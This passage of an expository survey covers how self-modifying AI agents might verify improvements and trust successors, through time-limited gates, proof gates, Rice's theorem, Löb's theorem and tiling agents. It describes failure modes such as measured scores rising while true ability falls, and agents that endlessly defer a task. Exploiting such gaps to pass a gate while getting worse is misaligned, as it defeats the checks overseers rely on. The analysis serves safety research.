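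The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program that always returns an answer. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the loop. This does not mean that human reviewers would do better on the difficult candidate changes, and people have no known method for solving the halting problem either.

### Time limits restore the guarantee

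The impossibility depends on programs that may run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues next suppose that the gate fixes limits beforehand on the number of candidates, the time taken to generate each one, and the number of steps each has to output 1. The gate can then run the candidates and return the first one that scores higher than the old agent. If there is an improvement within the limits, the gate will find one.

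The contrary candidate no longer works because it has to run the whole gate inside itself, and it doesn't have enough steps to finish. Suppose there are 20 candidates and each is allowed 1,000 steps. The gate may need 20,000 steps to try them all, so the contrary candidate is cut off after 1,000 steps, before it outputs anything, and scores 0.

This is ordinary timed testing, and it needs no proofs. It is less practical for agents that interact with the world. Moser and colleagues extend the result to that case, but only if the gate has the probability of every possible reaction and can add up the results of every possible history. An agent that gets one of ten possible observations at each of 20 steps has up to 10<sup>20</sup> histories. A real gate would have to sample a few of them, so its results could again be wrong.

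The guarantee also covers only the score measured within the limits. Moser and colleagues give a family of examples that show what can go wrong over several rounds. In a version with ten tasks, the true score counts every task the agent eventually solves, while the measured score counts only those it solves before a time limit. The original agent solves all ten, but too slowly for any to count. Each new version solves one more task in time but stops solving another slow one, so the measured score rises while the true score falls.

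| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After change 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After change 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After change 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After change 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After change 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that requires a higher measured score accepts all five changes, which leave the agent able to do half of what it could do at the start. This happens even though nobody has tried to fool the gate and no candidate contains a copy of it. It is also worse than the drift that Ganesan's gate allows, where an agent can decline through small measured drops. A stricter gate would stop those drops, but here the measured score rises with every change.

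Requiring proof that each change raises the measured score would make no difference, because each change does raise it. Proof about the true score would help. Testing can't show what a slow program will output until it finishes, but a proof often can, for example by showing that the program idles for a while and then prints 1. The agent could be required to prove that the new version solves every task the old one solved, however slowly. The first change in the table would fail because it gives up a task, so no such proof exists. Moser and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy: repeating the evaluation every so often with a longer time limit. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the agent learned when the longer evaluations took place.

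### Improvements that someone can prove

Some claims of improvement can be proved in a small enough setting. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026), a simple program has to repair small logical circuits by changing their operators. A circuit with four inputs has two operators at the bottom, each combining a pair of inputs, and one at the top that combines the two results. Every operator starts as AND and can be changed to OR or XOR (true if exactly one of the two inputs is true), but the program's original permissions let it change only the bottom two.

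Suppose the circuit should output 1 if the first two inputs are both 1 or the last two are both 1. No repair under the old permissions can achieve this. For inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, the circuit should output 1. But the bottom-right operator receives two zeros, so it outputs 0 whether it is AND, OR or XOR. The top operator is AND, so the whole circuit outputs 0. If the repair program may also change the top operator to OR, it can produce a correct circuit. This proves that the new permissions allow a repair that was impossible before, whichever search method the program uses.

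Lu contrasts this with a change that only made the search faster. In circuits with eight inputs and all operators open to change, trying repairs blindly took 1,094 checks on average. When the program used each failed check to rule out other candidates, the average fell to about 10. Both methods could eventually find a repair for the same 2,187 targets. A benchmark that limited the number of checks would show a large gain, although the agent could not solve anything new.

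A change can bring one kind of improvement while making the other worse. Wider permissions give the program more repairs to search through, so it may solve fewer problems within a fixed budget. Lu therefore treats the choice of a successor as a separate question. That choice needs evidence that the measured gain was not luck after many attempts and that it will carry over to real use, and a proof that the agent can now do something new shows neither.

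### Does a guarantee survive the next change?

A separate question is whether an agent known to be safe will still be safe after it modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can decide this for every system, even given that the present version is safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe through a modification.

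Suppose a safe agent plans to replace itself with a successor that runs some calculation and, if the calculation finishes, deletes the user's files. The successor is safe exactly when the calculation runs forever. A method that could always predict whether a change preserves safety could therefore also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this result that automatic certification can last only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing in any meaningful way, which he regards as narrow AI rather than general AI. He also argues that having one general AI supervise another doesn't help, because any supervisor capable of checking a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end.

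The theorem is sound, but the conclusion goes too far when applied to proof gates. The theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every modification. A proof gate doesn't need such a method, because it can reject any modification that lacks a proof. In the example, it would reject the successor unless the agent could prove that the calculation never finishes. If the first version has the property and the gate admits only successors proved to have it, every later version will have it too, as long as the gate stays in place. The agent's behaviour can still change a great deal. Chlipala's self-compiling compiler, whose guarantee holds after any number of rounds, relies on the same kind of induction.

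The endless chain of supervisors is also less of a problem than it seems. A supervisor that had to understand a general AI would probably need to be as capable as one, but a proof checker doesn't have to understand the agent, because the agent does the difficult work of finding the proof.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses a method of this kind, proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its safety for the recipient to check. He counts it among several ways of containing an AI that each give up the freedom to make arbitrary modifications, a limit on how long verification takes, or the exactness of the guarantee. A proof gate mainly gives up the freedom to make arbitrary modifications. This is a fair description, but it leaves open how much of that freedom a useful agent needs.

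### The price of proving a narrow invariant

Rice's theorem applies to narrow invariants too. "Never spends more than 100" is a property of what a program does, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it holds, and a sound gate for it will reject some harmless changes. One example is a version of the contrary candidate that runs a copy of the gate on itself, then spends 200 if the gate accepts it and nothing if the gate rejects it. A sound gate has to reject this program, even though the program then spends nothing.

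But the agent can usually get around this kind of rejection by rewriting the code. It can put a check in front of every payment, as in the spending-cap example. The proof then only has to show that the check works and that every payment goes through it, whatever the rest of the program does. If the original program would never have exceeded the cap, the check never blocks a payment, and the new version does the same work slightly more slowly. Even the contrary candidate becomes acceptable, because the check would block its attempt to spend 200.

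If a program can check a property while it runs, requiring proof of that property rejects many programs but need not rule out any good behaviour. The agent only has to write its changes in a form that makes the proof easy. Improvement can't be checked this way. A scaffold can stop a payment before it happens, but it can't stop the agent from being worse than its predecessor, because that would require knowing how well the predecessor would have done on the same task and on all future tasks.

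Some properties don't allow this remedy either. A check can't enforce "always finishes the task eventually", because there is no single moment at which it could catch a violation. The same is true of "never reveals a secret" when the secret might leak indirectly, for instance through how long a reply takes. For these properties, the agent has to prove something about the whole program, and a good change may have no easily provable version. A gate can also restrict how the agent writes its code, for example by banning any direct use of the network. Such a rule concerns the program's text rather than its behavior, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply and the gate can decide every case. But the ban also blocks changes that use the network harmlessly.

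## Why can an agent not simply trust a successor that reasons as it does?

A gate that requires proof for each edit can keep its logic and its checker fixed while the agent changes. In a more ambitious design, the agent would use proof for all its own decisions, including the decision to build a successor, and the successor would do the same. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked whether such an agent could approve a successor with the same design and similar goals. If it could, the successor could approve another, and the design would repeat like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward version of this design fails.

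Here the parent can't approve even an exact copy of itself. This failure has a different source from the impossibility results of Moser and colleagues, which depend on strange programs written to contradict the gate.

### What the parent has to prove

Suppose a parent agent reasons in a logic *T* that includes the usual axioms for whole numbers. It takes an action only after finding a proof in *T* that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same logic. In this example, the actions are changes to the agent's own payment code, and a change is safe if total spending never exceeds 100 afterwards.

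The argument needs a little notation:

- *T* ⊢ *P* means that *T* proves the sentence *P*.
- □*P* is the sentence "*T* has a proof of *P*". Gödel showed how to write such sentences in arithmetic by giving every text a code number, so an agent can use *T* to reason about what *T* proves.
- *P* → *Q* means "if *P*, then *Q*", and *P* ↔ *Q* means that each implies the other.
- ∀*a* means "for every action *a*".

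Before building the successor, the parent needs a proof that everything the successor does will be safe:

*T* ⊢ ∀*a* (does(*a*) → safe(*a*))

By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove something close to this. The code makes a change only after finding a proof that the change is safe, so:

*T* ⊢ ∀*a* (does(*a*) → □safe(*a*))

The only difference is the box. To get rid of it, the parent has to go from "the successor has proved this safe" to "this is safe", for every action. Call this the trust step:

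*T* ⊢ ∀*a* (□safe(*a*) → safe(*a*))

The parent relies on *T* all the time, but it has never before needed the general statement that whatever *T* proves is true. When it finds a proof that a change is safe, it can act on the conclusion directly. It needs the general statement only to trust proofs it hasn't seen, which the successor will find later.

The parent could avoid the trust step if the successor's code checked every payment against the cap and the successor could not change that check. The parent could then prove from the code alone that spending stays within 100, whatever the successor believed. The problem arises when a proof is the only safeguard, as it is when the successor can rewrite the check.

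### Why not predict what the successor will do?

Working out each of the successor's actions in advance and checking them one by one, instead of relying on a general statement, would defeat the purpose of having a better successor. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make. If they had, they could have played as well as Deep Blue themselves. They still had good reason to expect strong play, because they understood how the program searched through possible continuations.

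An agent usually has to approve another agent's design without knowing its exact future choices, a general rule that Arbital calls Vinge's Principle. This is why the successor's actions appear in the formulas above only after "for every action". The parent reasons about the rule that selects the actions without specifying which actions will be selected.

The parent can't solve this problem by simulating its successor. To find out what the successor would do after an hour of thought, the parent would have to do the same hour of thinking, and repeat it for every situation the successor might face. Even if it predicted every action perfectly, it would still have to prove those actions safe, which is the work it wanted to hand over. *A simple model of the loebstacle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly argues that modelling a successor's decisions can't rule out a bad one unless the successor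 is in some sense less intelligent than the parent.

The parent could also supervise the successor by checking each of its proofs before it acts. Whether the problem arises at all with a fixed outside checker of this kind is a separate question. The parent in this section wants to build the successor and then let it act without such checks.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability, and Martin Löb answered him three years later with a more general result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, everything that ordinary arithmetic proves about the whole numbers is in fact true. Yet arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*" only when it already proves *P*. In symbols, Löb's theorem is:

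If *T* ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then *T* ⊢ *P*.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for arithmetic and for any reasonable logic that contains it:

1. If *T* proves *P*, then *T* also proves □*P*. (A computer can check a proof, and *T* can reproduce the check.)
2. *T* proves □(*P* → *Q*) → (□*P* → □*Q*). (Given a proof of "if *P*, then *Q*" and a proof of *P*, put them together to get a proof of *Q*.)
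3. *T* proves □*P* → □□*P*. (This is the first fact again, but proved inside *T*.)

It also uses Gödel's method for writing sentences that refer to themselves. For any sentence *P*, there is a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Suppose that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Then *T* proves every line below.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □*P* → *P* | The assumption |
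| 2 | *L* ↔ (□*L* → *P*) | The choice of *L* |
| 3 | □(*L* → (□*L* → *P*)) | Line 2, read from left to right, and fact 1 |
| 4 | □*L* → □(□*L* → *P*) | Line 3 and fact 2 |
| 5 | □*L* → (□□*L* → □*P*) | Line 4 and fact 2 |
| 6 | □*L* → □□*L* | Fact 3 |
| 7 | □*L* → □*P* | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □*L* → *P* | Lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | *L* | Line 8 and line 2, read from right to left |
| 10 | □*L* | Line 9 and fact 1 |
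| 11 | *P* | Lines 8 and 10 |

The proof states the assumption but doesn't use it until line 8. Without it, *T* can already prove, for any *P*, that a proof of *L* would yield a proof of *P*. Line 8 then uses the assumption to replace "a proof of *P*" with *P* itself, which is enough to prove *L* and therefore *P*.

Suppose the parent could prove the trust step. The step covers every action, including one that deletes the cap and then spends 200, so *T* proves that if this action is provably safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves that the action is safe. But *T* also proves that it isn't, because 200 is more than 100, so *T* is inconsistent. A parent with a consistent logic therefore can't prove the trust step.

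The parent can prove the step from "the successor has proved this action safe" to "this action is safe" if it has already proved the action safe itself, since "if *X*, then *P*" follows from *P* whatever *X* is. By Löb's theorem, it can't prove the step in any other case. The parent can therefore trust the successor's proofs only for actions it could have proved safe itself, and for those it didn't need to trust the successor.

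### The special case of a contradiction

Let *P* be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □*P* → *P* means that *T* does not prove 0 = 1, which is equivalent to *T* being consistent in a logic where anything follows from a contradiction. So by Löb's theorem, if *T* proves its own consistency, then *T* proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he published in 1931, long before Löb's result.

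A logic with the axiom scheme "whatever this logic proves is true" is therefore inconsistent. One instance of the scheme is "if this logic proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and from this the logic can prove 0 = 1. An agent that used this logic would be dangerous because it could prove that any action was safe.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem extends beyond arithmetic to several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. These logics contain counterparts of the three facts above. Logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, which is another form of the trust step. Logics of belief assume less, often only that an agent's beliefs never contradict each other, but even that asserts consistency. The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer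 science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reflect on their own reasoning. The models work well enough for agents that don't, because constructing *L* requires self-reference.

### What the obstacle does and does not rule out

If *T* proves only true things, every action the successor takes will be safe, and a person who accepts *T* can see this from outside. The parent still has to reject the successor because it can't prove this itself. In the terms used for gates, the parent remains sound but is not complete, and it fails in the case that matters most for an agent meant to keep its design through many changes.

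A parent can fully certify a successor that doesn't act on proofs, such as one with a fixed payment check, and it can certify one that reasons in a weaker logic. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* therefore overstates the obstacle when it concludes that a structural successor cannot be fully certified. The paper does add that such constraints limit recursive self-improvement without making it impossible.

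An agent faces the same obstacle even without a successor. Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), considers a machine preparing to rewrite its own source code and points out that it can't even affirm that its reasoning before the rewrite is sound. An agent that changes nothing and keeps running will later act on proofs it hasn't found yet, so it can't prove now that continuing to run is safe. Arbital likewise describes an agent's decision to think for another minute as a case of reasoning about a mind whose outputs it can't predict. An agent that needed proof before every such decision could hardly do anything.

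The result depends on the demand for proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Reasoning this way is one of several proposed ways to avoid the obstacle.

### A chain of ever weaker successors

A parent can trust a successor whose logic is weaker than its own. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic, and let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> plus axioms stating that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the new axioms cover only proofs in *T*<sub>0</sub>, not proofs in *T*<sub>1</sub>. *T*<sub>2</sub> then adds the same kind of axioms about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and *T*<sub>3</sub> adds them about *T*<sub>2</sub>. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) traces this construction to Alan Turing, who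 added one statement of consistency at a time, and to Solomon Feferman, who extended it to the stronger axioms used here.

A parent that reasons in *T*<sub>3</sub> can prove the trust step for a successor that reasons in *T*<sub>2</sub>. It can't do so for another agent using *T*<sub>3</sub>, and certainly not for one using *T*<sub>4</sub>, which would prove everything *T*<sub>3</sub> does and more. If each agent picks the strongest successor it can approve, the family goes like this:

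| Agent | Its logic | Strongest logic it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | *T*<sub>3</sub> | *T*<sub>2</sub> |
| First successor | *T*<sub>2</sub> | *T*<sub>1</sub> |
| Second successor | *T*<sub>1</sub> | *T*<sub>0</sub> |
| Third successor | *T*<sub>0</sub> | Only something weaker than full arithmetic |

So the parent gets three successors that can use all of arithmetic, after which the line of successors either ends or also loses parts of arithmetic.

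Each step down also rules out some safe actions. Suppose a program searches all proofs in *T*<sub>0</sub> for a contradiction and removes the spending cap if it finds one. Arithmetic is consistent, so the program will search forever and never remove the cap. The first two successors can prove this because their logics include trust in *T*<sub>0</sub>. The third can't, so it has to refuse to run the program even though it is harmless.

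That program is contrived, but the loss also affects more natural mathematics. In the hydra game, which Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris described in 1982, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, and after most cuts it grows extra copies of the part around the cut. The monster always dies eventually, however badly the player chooses. *T*<sub>0</sub> can prove this for any particular height of monster, but not for all heights at once. However, *T*<sub>0</sub> can prove that it has a proof for each height, and *T*<sub>1</sub> adds the assumption that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, so *T*<sub>1</sub> can prove the result for all heights. An agent that went from *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>0</sub> could no longer prove that a program playing this game always finishes.

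A parent could start with a million layers instead of three. That is more than the number of changes any current agent makes, and proofs about spending caps rarely need anything like the hydra theorem. This is a reasonable practical solution, but it is less satisfying for an agent that is supposed to improve, because each successor could prove less than its parent and the number of generations would be fixed at the start.

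### Starting from infinity

Starting with infinitely many layers instead of a million doesn't stop them from running out. Let *T*<sub>ω</sub> contain all the axioms of *T*<sub>0</sub>, *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and so on, where ω is the first number after all the finite ones. A parent that reasons in *T*<sub>ω</sub> can trust each finite layer, but it can't prove that all of them are trustworthy together, since this would amount to trusting *T*<sub>ω</sub> itself. So it has to build its successor on a particular finite layer. If it chooses layer 5,000, the next successor gets layer 4,999.

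Mathematicians can continue counting past ω, to ω + 1, ω + 2 and far beyond. These numbers are called ordinals, and each has a logic built in the same way. But any decreasing sequence of ordinals must end after finitely many steps. Successive agents could go from ω + 2 to ω + 1, then ω, then 5,000, then 4,999 and eventually 0. Starting higher lets the agents put off choosing a finite number, which may be very large, but they must eventually choose one.

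Infinite towers also depend on how they are described. An agent can't store infinitely many axioms, so it needs a finite description that generates them, and different descriptions of the same ordinal can give different logics. Walsh recounts a theorem of Turing's about true statements that something never happens, such as "this program never spends more than 100". For any such statement, some description of a tower with ω + 1 layers gives a logic that proves it. The truth of the statement is hidden in the description, and the added layers of trust contribute nothing to the proof. An agent can't use this to prove every safe program safe, because it would already have to know that a program was safe to pick the right description. Turing himself wrote that the theorem was "of no value".

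Another possibility is to look for an endless sequence of logics that doesn't rely on ordinals, in which each logic can prove the next trustworthy. Whether such a sequence exists depends on how much the parent wants to know about its successor's logic. If consistency is enough, the answer is yes. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, note that there are endless chains of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent, though every known example is artificial.

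Consistency is enough for some safety claims. A consistent logic that includes arithmetic can't wrongly prove that a fully specified program never exceeds its spending cap. If the program exceeded the cap at some step, the logic could also prove that by following the program to that step, and so would contradict itself. But a consistent logic can wrongly prove that something will eventually happen, for example that a search will succeed when it actually runs forever. An agent that has to achieve a goal as well as stay within a limit therefore needs more than consistency from its successor's logic.

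Pakhomov and Walsh prove that the endless chains disappear if the parent demands enough. Their requirement covers statements about every possible set of whole numbers, such as "this program finishes whatever endless stream of inputs it receives". Each logic must prove that any statement of this kind that the next logic proves is true. No endless chain meets this requirement if all its logics really do prove only true statements of this kind and include a modest base theory of numbers and sets.

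## What ways around the Löbian obstacle have been found, and what do they cost?

If an agent can trust only successors that use a weaker logic, each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore looked for chains of agents whose logic never weakens. They found two, each with a strange side effect. Later researchers changed the logic or replaced proof with probability.

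Simple patches tend to fail. One such patch lets an agent take an action whenever it proves a sentence *S* that means "this action is safe, or *T* proves *S*", in the hope that a chain of proofs about proofs must end in a real proof of safety. But *S* follows from □*S* by definition, so *T* proves □*S* → *S*, and by Löb's theorem *T* proves *S*. The agent could then take any action, including deleting the spending cap.

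### A chain of logics that never weakens

Suppose logics *U*<sub>0</sub>, *U*<sub>1</sub>, *U*<sub>2</sub> and so on each contain ordinary arithmetic plus axioms stating that whatever the next one proves is true. A parent using *U*<sub>5</sub> could approve a successor using *U*<sub>6</sub>, and this could continue indefinitely, but the logics are inconsistent. They all have the same form, so adding one to every index turns a proof of 0 = 1 in *U*<sub>0</sub> into a proof of 0 = 1 in *U*<sub>1</sub>. *U*<sub>0</sub> can prove this, and its axioms also imply that *U*<sub>1</sub> never proves 0 = 1. *U*<sub>0</sub> therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

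Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the chain with a guard. Let *G*(*n*) say that the number *n* is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in standard set theory, which is much stronger than arithmetic. The trust axioms of *U*<sub>*n*</sub> become:

*G*(*n*) → (if *U*<sub>*n*+1</sub> proves *P*, then *P*)

An agent using *U*<sub>5</sub> can quickly check that 5 is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in set theory, and can then trust *U*<sub>6</sub>. Its successor checks 6, and so on forever. But to raise every index in a proof, *U*<sub>0</sub> would have to prove that *G* holds for all numbers at once, meaning that no number is the code of such a proof. That amounts to proving set theory consistent, which arithmetic can't do.

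The repaired chain is consistent if set theory is. Suppose *U*<sub>0</sub> proved a contradiction. The error would have to come from accepting a false theorem of *U*<sub>1</sub>, which would come from accepting a false theorem of *U*<sub>2</sub>, and so on, with the guard true every time. This reasoning can be carried out in a theory slightly stronger than arithmetic, so the contradiction would yield a proof in that theory that set theory is consistent, which the theory is too weak to prove.

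The price is a false belief. Every logic in the chain proves that set theory is *in*consistent, and Löb's theorem is again responsible:

1. Let *C* say that *G* holds for every number, and let *Q* say that every logic in the chain proves "not *C*".
2. Suppose arithmetic proved *Q*. Each *U*<sub>*n*</sub> contains arithmetic, so it would prove that *U*<sub>*n*+1</sub> proves "not *C*".
3. If *C* is true, the guard holds and *U*<sub>*n*</sub> can trust *U*<sub>*n*+1</sub>, which gives "not *C*". So *C* implies its own negation, and *U*<sub>*n*</sub> proves "not *C*".
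4. Arithmetic can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if *Q* is provable, then *Q*". By Löb's theorem, it proves *Q*.

Because the agent's logic is consistent, its proofs that a program never exceeds its spending cap are still reliable. But the agent can also wrongly prove that a search for a contradiction in set theory will succeed.

### The task that every agent leaves to the next

This kind of error can stop a chain of agents from doing its job, a problem known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agents have to make one backup, on any day they like. A different agent runs each day and uses the next logic in the chain. Its rule is to make the backup unless it can prove that, if it leaves the task, some later agent will make the backup. On day *n*, the agent can argue as follows:

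1. Tomorrow's agent will either make the backup or leave the task.
2. If it leaves the task, it will have proved in *U*<sub>*n*+1</sub> that a later agent will then make the backup.
3. *G*(*n*) is true, so whatever *U*<sub>*n*+1</sub> proves is true.
4. Either way, some agent will make the backup, so today's agent can leave the task.

Every later agent argues the same way, so no agent breaks its rule and none ever makes the backup. Their false belief about set theory lets the agents be this wrong without contradicting themselves. Each agent's logic implies that the guard fails at some later number, where the axioms no longer let an agent rely on its successor, but the guard never actually fails.

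A logic that proves only true statements can't lead to this outcome, because an agent would leave the task only if some later agent would actually do it. A deadline also helps. If the backup is due by Friday, Friday's agent can't prove that leaving it is fine, so it has to make the backup.

### Safe for an unknown number of steps

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second construction, all the agents use the same logic. It contains a symbol *k* that stands for some whole number, but no axiom fixes which one. The trust axioms say:

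If *k* > 0 and this logic proves *P*(*k*), then *P*(*k* − 1).

Suppose a parent agent makes a change only after proving that spending will stay within the cap for the next *k* steps. The parent takes one step to build a successor. The successor acts only on proofs that the cap will hold for *k* steps, and the parent's axiom lets it conclude from such a proof that the cap will hold for *k* − 1 steps. Adding the parent's own step gives the *k* steps its rule requires. If *k* is 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same logic as itself, and that successor can approve another in the same way.

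The logic is consistent because its axioms are true for every *k*. They are trivially true when *k* is 0. If they are true for one value of *k*, then so is everything the logic proves, and that is all the axioms require for the next value. Someone reasoning outside the system can therefore conclude that the cap holds for any number of steps.

The agent can't draw that conclusion. It can't prove even that *k* is at least 1, and it's unclear what *k* would mean to an agent that used this logic to reason about the world. The construction also handles limits better than tasks. An agent that had to make a backup couldn't rule out that *k* is 0, and if *k* is 0, it has no grounds for trusting its successor's proofs, so it would make the backup itself. That avoids procrastination, but it also prevents the agent from delegating a task to a successor that would do it better, unless the agent can tell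 from the successor's code that the successor will do the task.

### Assertible, but not necessarily true

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* uses assertibility, a weaker notion than truth. *W*(*P*) means that *P* is assertible, or roughly that *P* has a perfect rational justification. Weaver's logic includes the axiom *P* → *W*(*P*) but not the reverse. It can prove that all its theorems are assertible, including those nobody has proved yet. Weaver adds a rule that if *P* permits an action, so does *W*(*P*).

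Weaver's rule lets an agent act on an assistant's report that it has proved a change safe. With ordinary logic, the agent would still have to check the proof line by line. A simpler rule, under which "*T* proves *P*" permits whatever *P* permits, fails if the agent learns only that "either the change is safe or *T* proves it safe". That should be enough to justify the change, but the agent can't tell which half is true. In Weaver's logic it doesn't need to, because both halves imply that "the change is safe" is assertible.

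Weaver's logic has to leave out the reverse step, from "assertible" to "true". Let *L* be a sentence that means "*L* is not assertible". If *L* were true, it would be assertible by Weaver's axiom, contradicting *L*, so the logic proves "not *L*". If the logic also had the axiom *W*(*L*) → *L*, it could then prove that *L* is not assertible. But that is *L* itself, so the logic would be inconsistent. For a similar reason, Weaver also has to give up the classical rule that every statement is either true or false for statements about assertibility.

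Letting a successor act on its own is harder. Weaver introduces an endless list of numbers κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>, κ<sub>3</sub>, …, each exactly one more than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't form such a list, but no proof can derive a contradiction from it, because any single proof uses only finitely many of its numbers. The first agent acts on a proof that its goal is assertible κ<sub>1</sub> times over, meaning *W*(*W*(…*W*(goal)…)) with κ<sub>1</sub> layers. Its successor needs a proof with κ<sub>2</sub> layers. Relying on the successor's proof adds one layer, which brings the total to κ<sub>1</sub>, so the first agent may build the successor.

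Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists. The solution also doesn't prevent procrastination. Building a successor counts as an action, so every agent can satisfy its rule by building the next one, and the goal may never be achieved. Weaver also makes a simpler suggestion, that the successor should prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

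### Dropping an assumption behind Löb's theorem

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two logics that block the derivation of Löb's theorem by dropping one of its assumptions. In both, an agent that believes *P* need not believe that it believes *P*, and likewise for knowledge. The stronger logic adds that an agent believes *P* only if its beliefs allow that it knows *P*. This modest requirement suits people fairly well.

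But the repair is incomplete. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that it knows every theorem. Take the sentence *M*, "the agent does not know *M*". If the agent knew *M*, then *M* would be true and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know *M*, which is exactly what *M* states. *M* is therefore a theorem, and by the rule the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this kind of paradox in 1960, and it doesn't use the assumption that the new logics drop. It arises in both logics once they can express *M*, and according to the paper, a logic for humanlike agents must allow such sentences. The argument doesn't apply to the axioms for belief alone, because beliefs don't have to be true.

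An agent that acts on formal proofs couldn't use the remedy anyway, because it can't give up the principle that if *P* is provable, then it is provable that *P* is provable, which is a fact about proofs.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need certainty about its successor. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a way for such an agent to reason about its own probabilities.

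Here too, an agent cannot know its own probabilities exactly. Let *R* be the sentence "the agent gives *R* a probability below 0.5". If the agent knows that it gives *R* a probability below 0.5, such as 0.3, it can see that *R* is true and should give it 1. If it knows that it gives *R* a probability of 0.5 or more, such as 0.8, it can see that *R* is false and should give it 0.

Christiano and his co-authors require slightly less, namely that if the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. The agent can then give *R* a probability of exactly 0.5. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer limits on either side of 0.5, but it is not certain whether the probability is below 0.5. They proved that a consistent assignment of probabilities can meet this requirement for every sentence at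 once.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that the small gap is necessary. It starts from a minimal set of axioms for an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, then adds the rule that an agent certain of something is certain that it is certain. This leads to a contradiction:

1. Let *N* be the sentence "the agent is not certain of *N*".
2. If the agent were certain of *N*, the rule would make it certain that it was certain of *N*. It would then be certain that *N* is false.
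3. It can't be certain of both *N* and its negation, so it is not certain of *N*.
4. That is what *N* says, so *N* is a theorem, and the agent is certain of every theorem.

The principle of Christiano and his co-authors avoids this because an agent that is certain of a sentence knows that its probability is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, but is never certain that the probability is exactly 1.

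No computer could calculate such probabilities for every sentence. A related device, the reflective oracle, lets a computation look up the result of any other computation, including one that consults the oracle. Abram Demski's *seeking collaborators* points out that this makes trust too easy, because a parent that can look up everything its successor will do doesn't have to trust it.

### Beliefs as prices in a market

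In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors described logical induction, a method that computes probabilities for mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Simulated traders buy and sell these tickets, and the method sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

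Self-trust follows from this. Suppose today's price for "this program eventually stops" is 0.60, but the agent expects its price next month to be 0.80 on average. A trader could buy now, sell next month and do the same with other statements. The method must eventually remove such opportunities, so the agent's current probability comes to match the probability it expects to assign later. The agent also learns to defer to its later self. When it assumes that its later self will give a statement a probability of at least 0.9, it gives the statement about 0.9 or more now, without having seen the later reasoning.

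But these guarantees hold only in the long run. As Demski and colleagues note, the early beliefs can be almost anything, and the algorithm is much too slow to use in practice.

*seeking collaborators* credits a limited tiling result for agents of this kind to Sam Eisenstat. The agent eventually stops preferring to hand its next actions to another program, if the number of actions is fixed in advance and the other program has to choose them quickly and without looking at the environment. Longer stretches are difficult because the agent's uncertainty about the value of trusting itself adds up. If it might be wrong by 0.01 at each step, on a scale from 0 to 1, then over 100 steps the errors could cover the whole scale.

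The result also assumes that the agent's early actions determine nearly all of the value it can obtain. This rules out the procrastination paradox. If a backup is worth 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow and 0.81 the day after, putting it off forever is worth nothing, and the agent loses 0.1 by waiting one day. A goal like "make a backup on some day" doesn't meet the assumption, because no finite number of days without a backup shows that the agent will fail.

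### When would an agent want to change itself?

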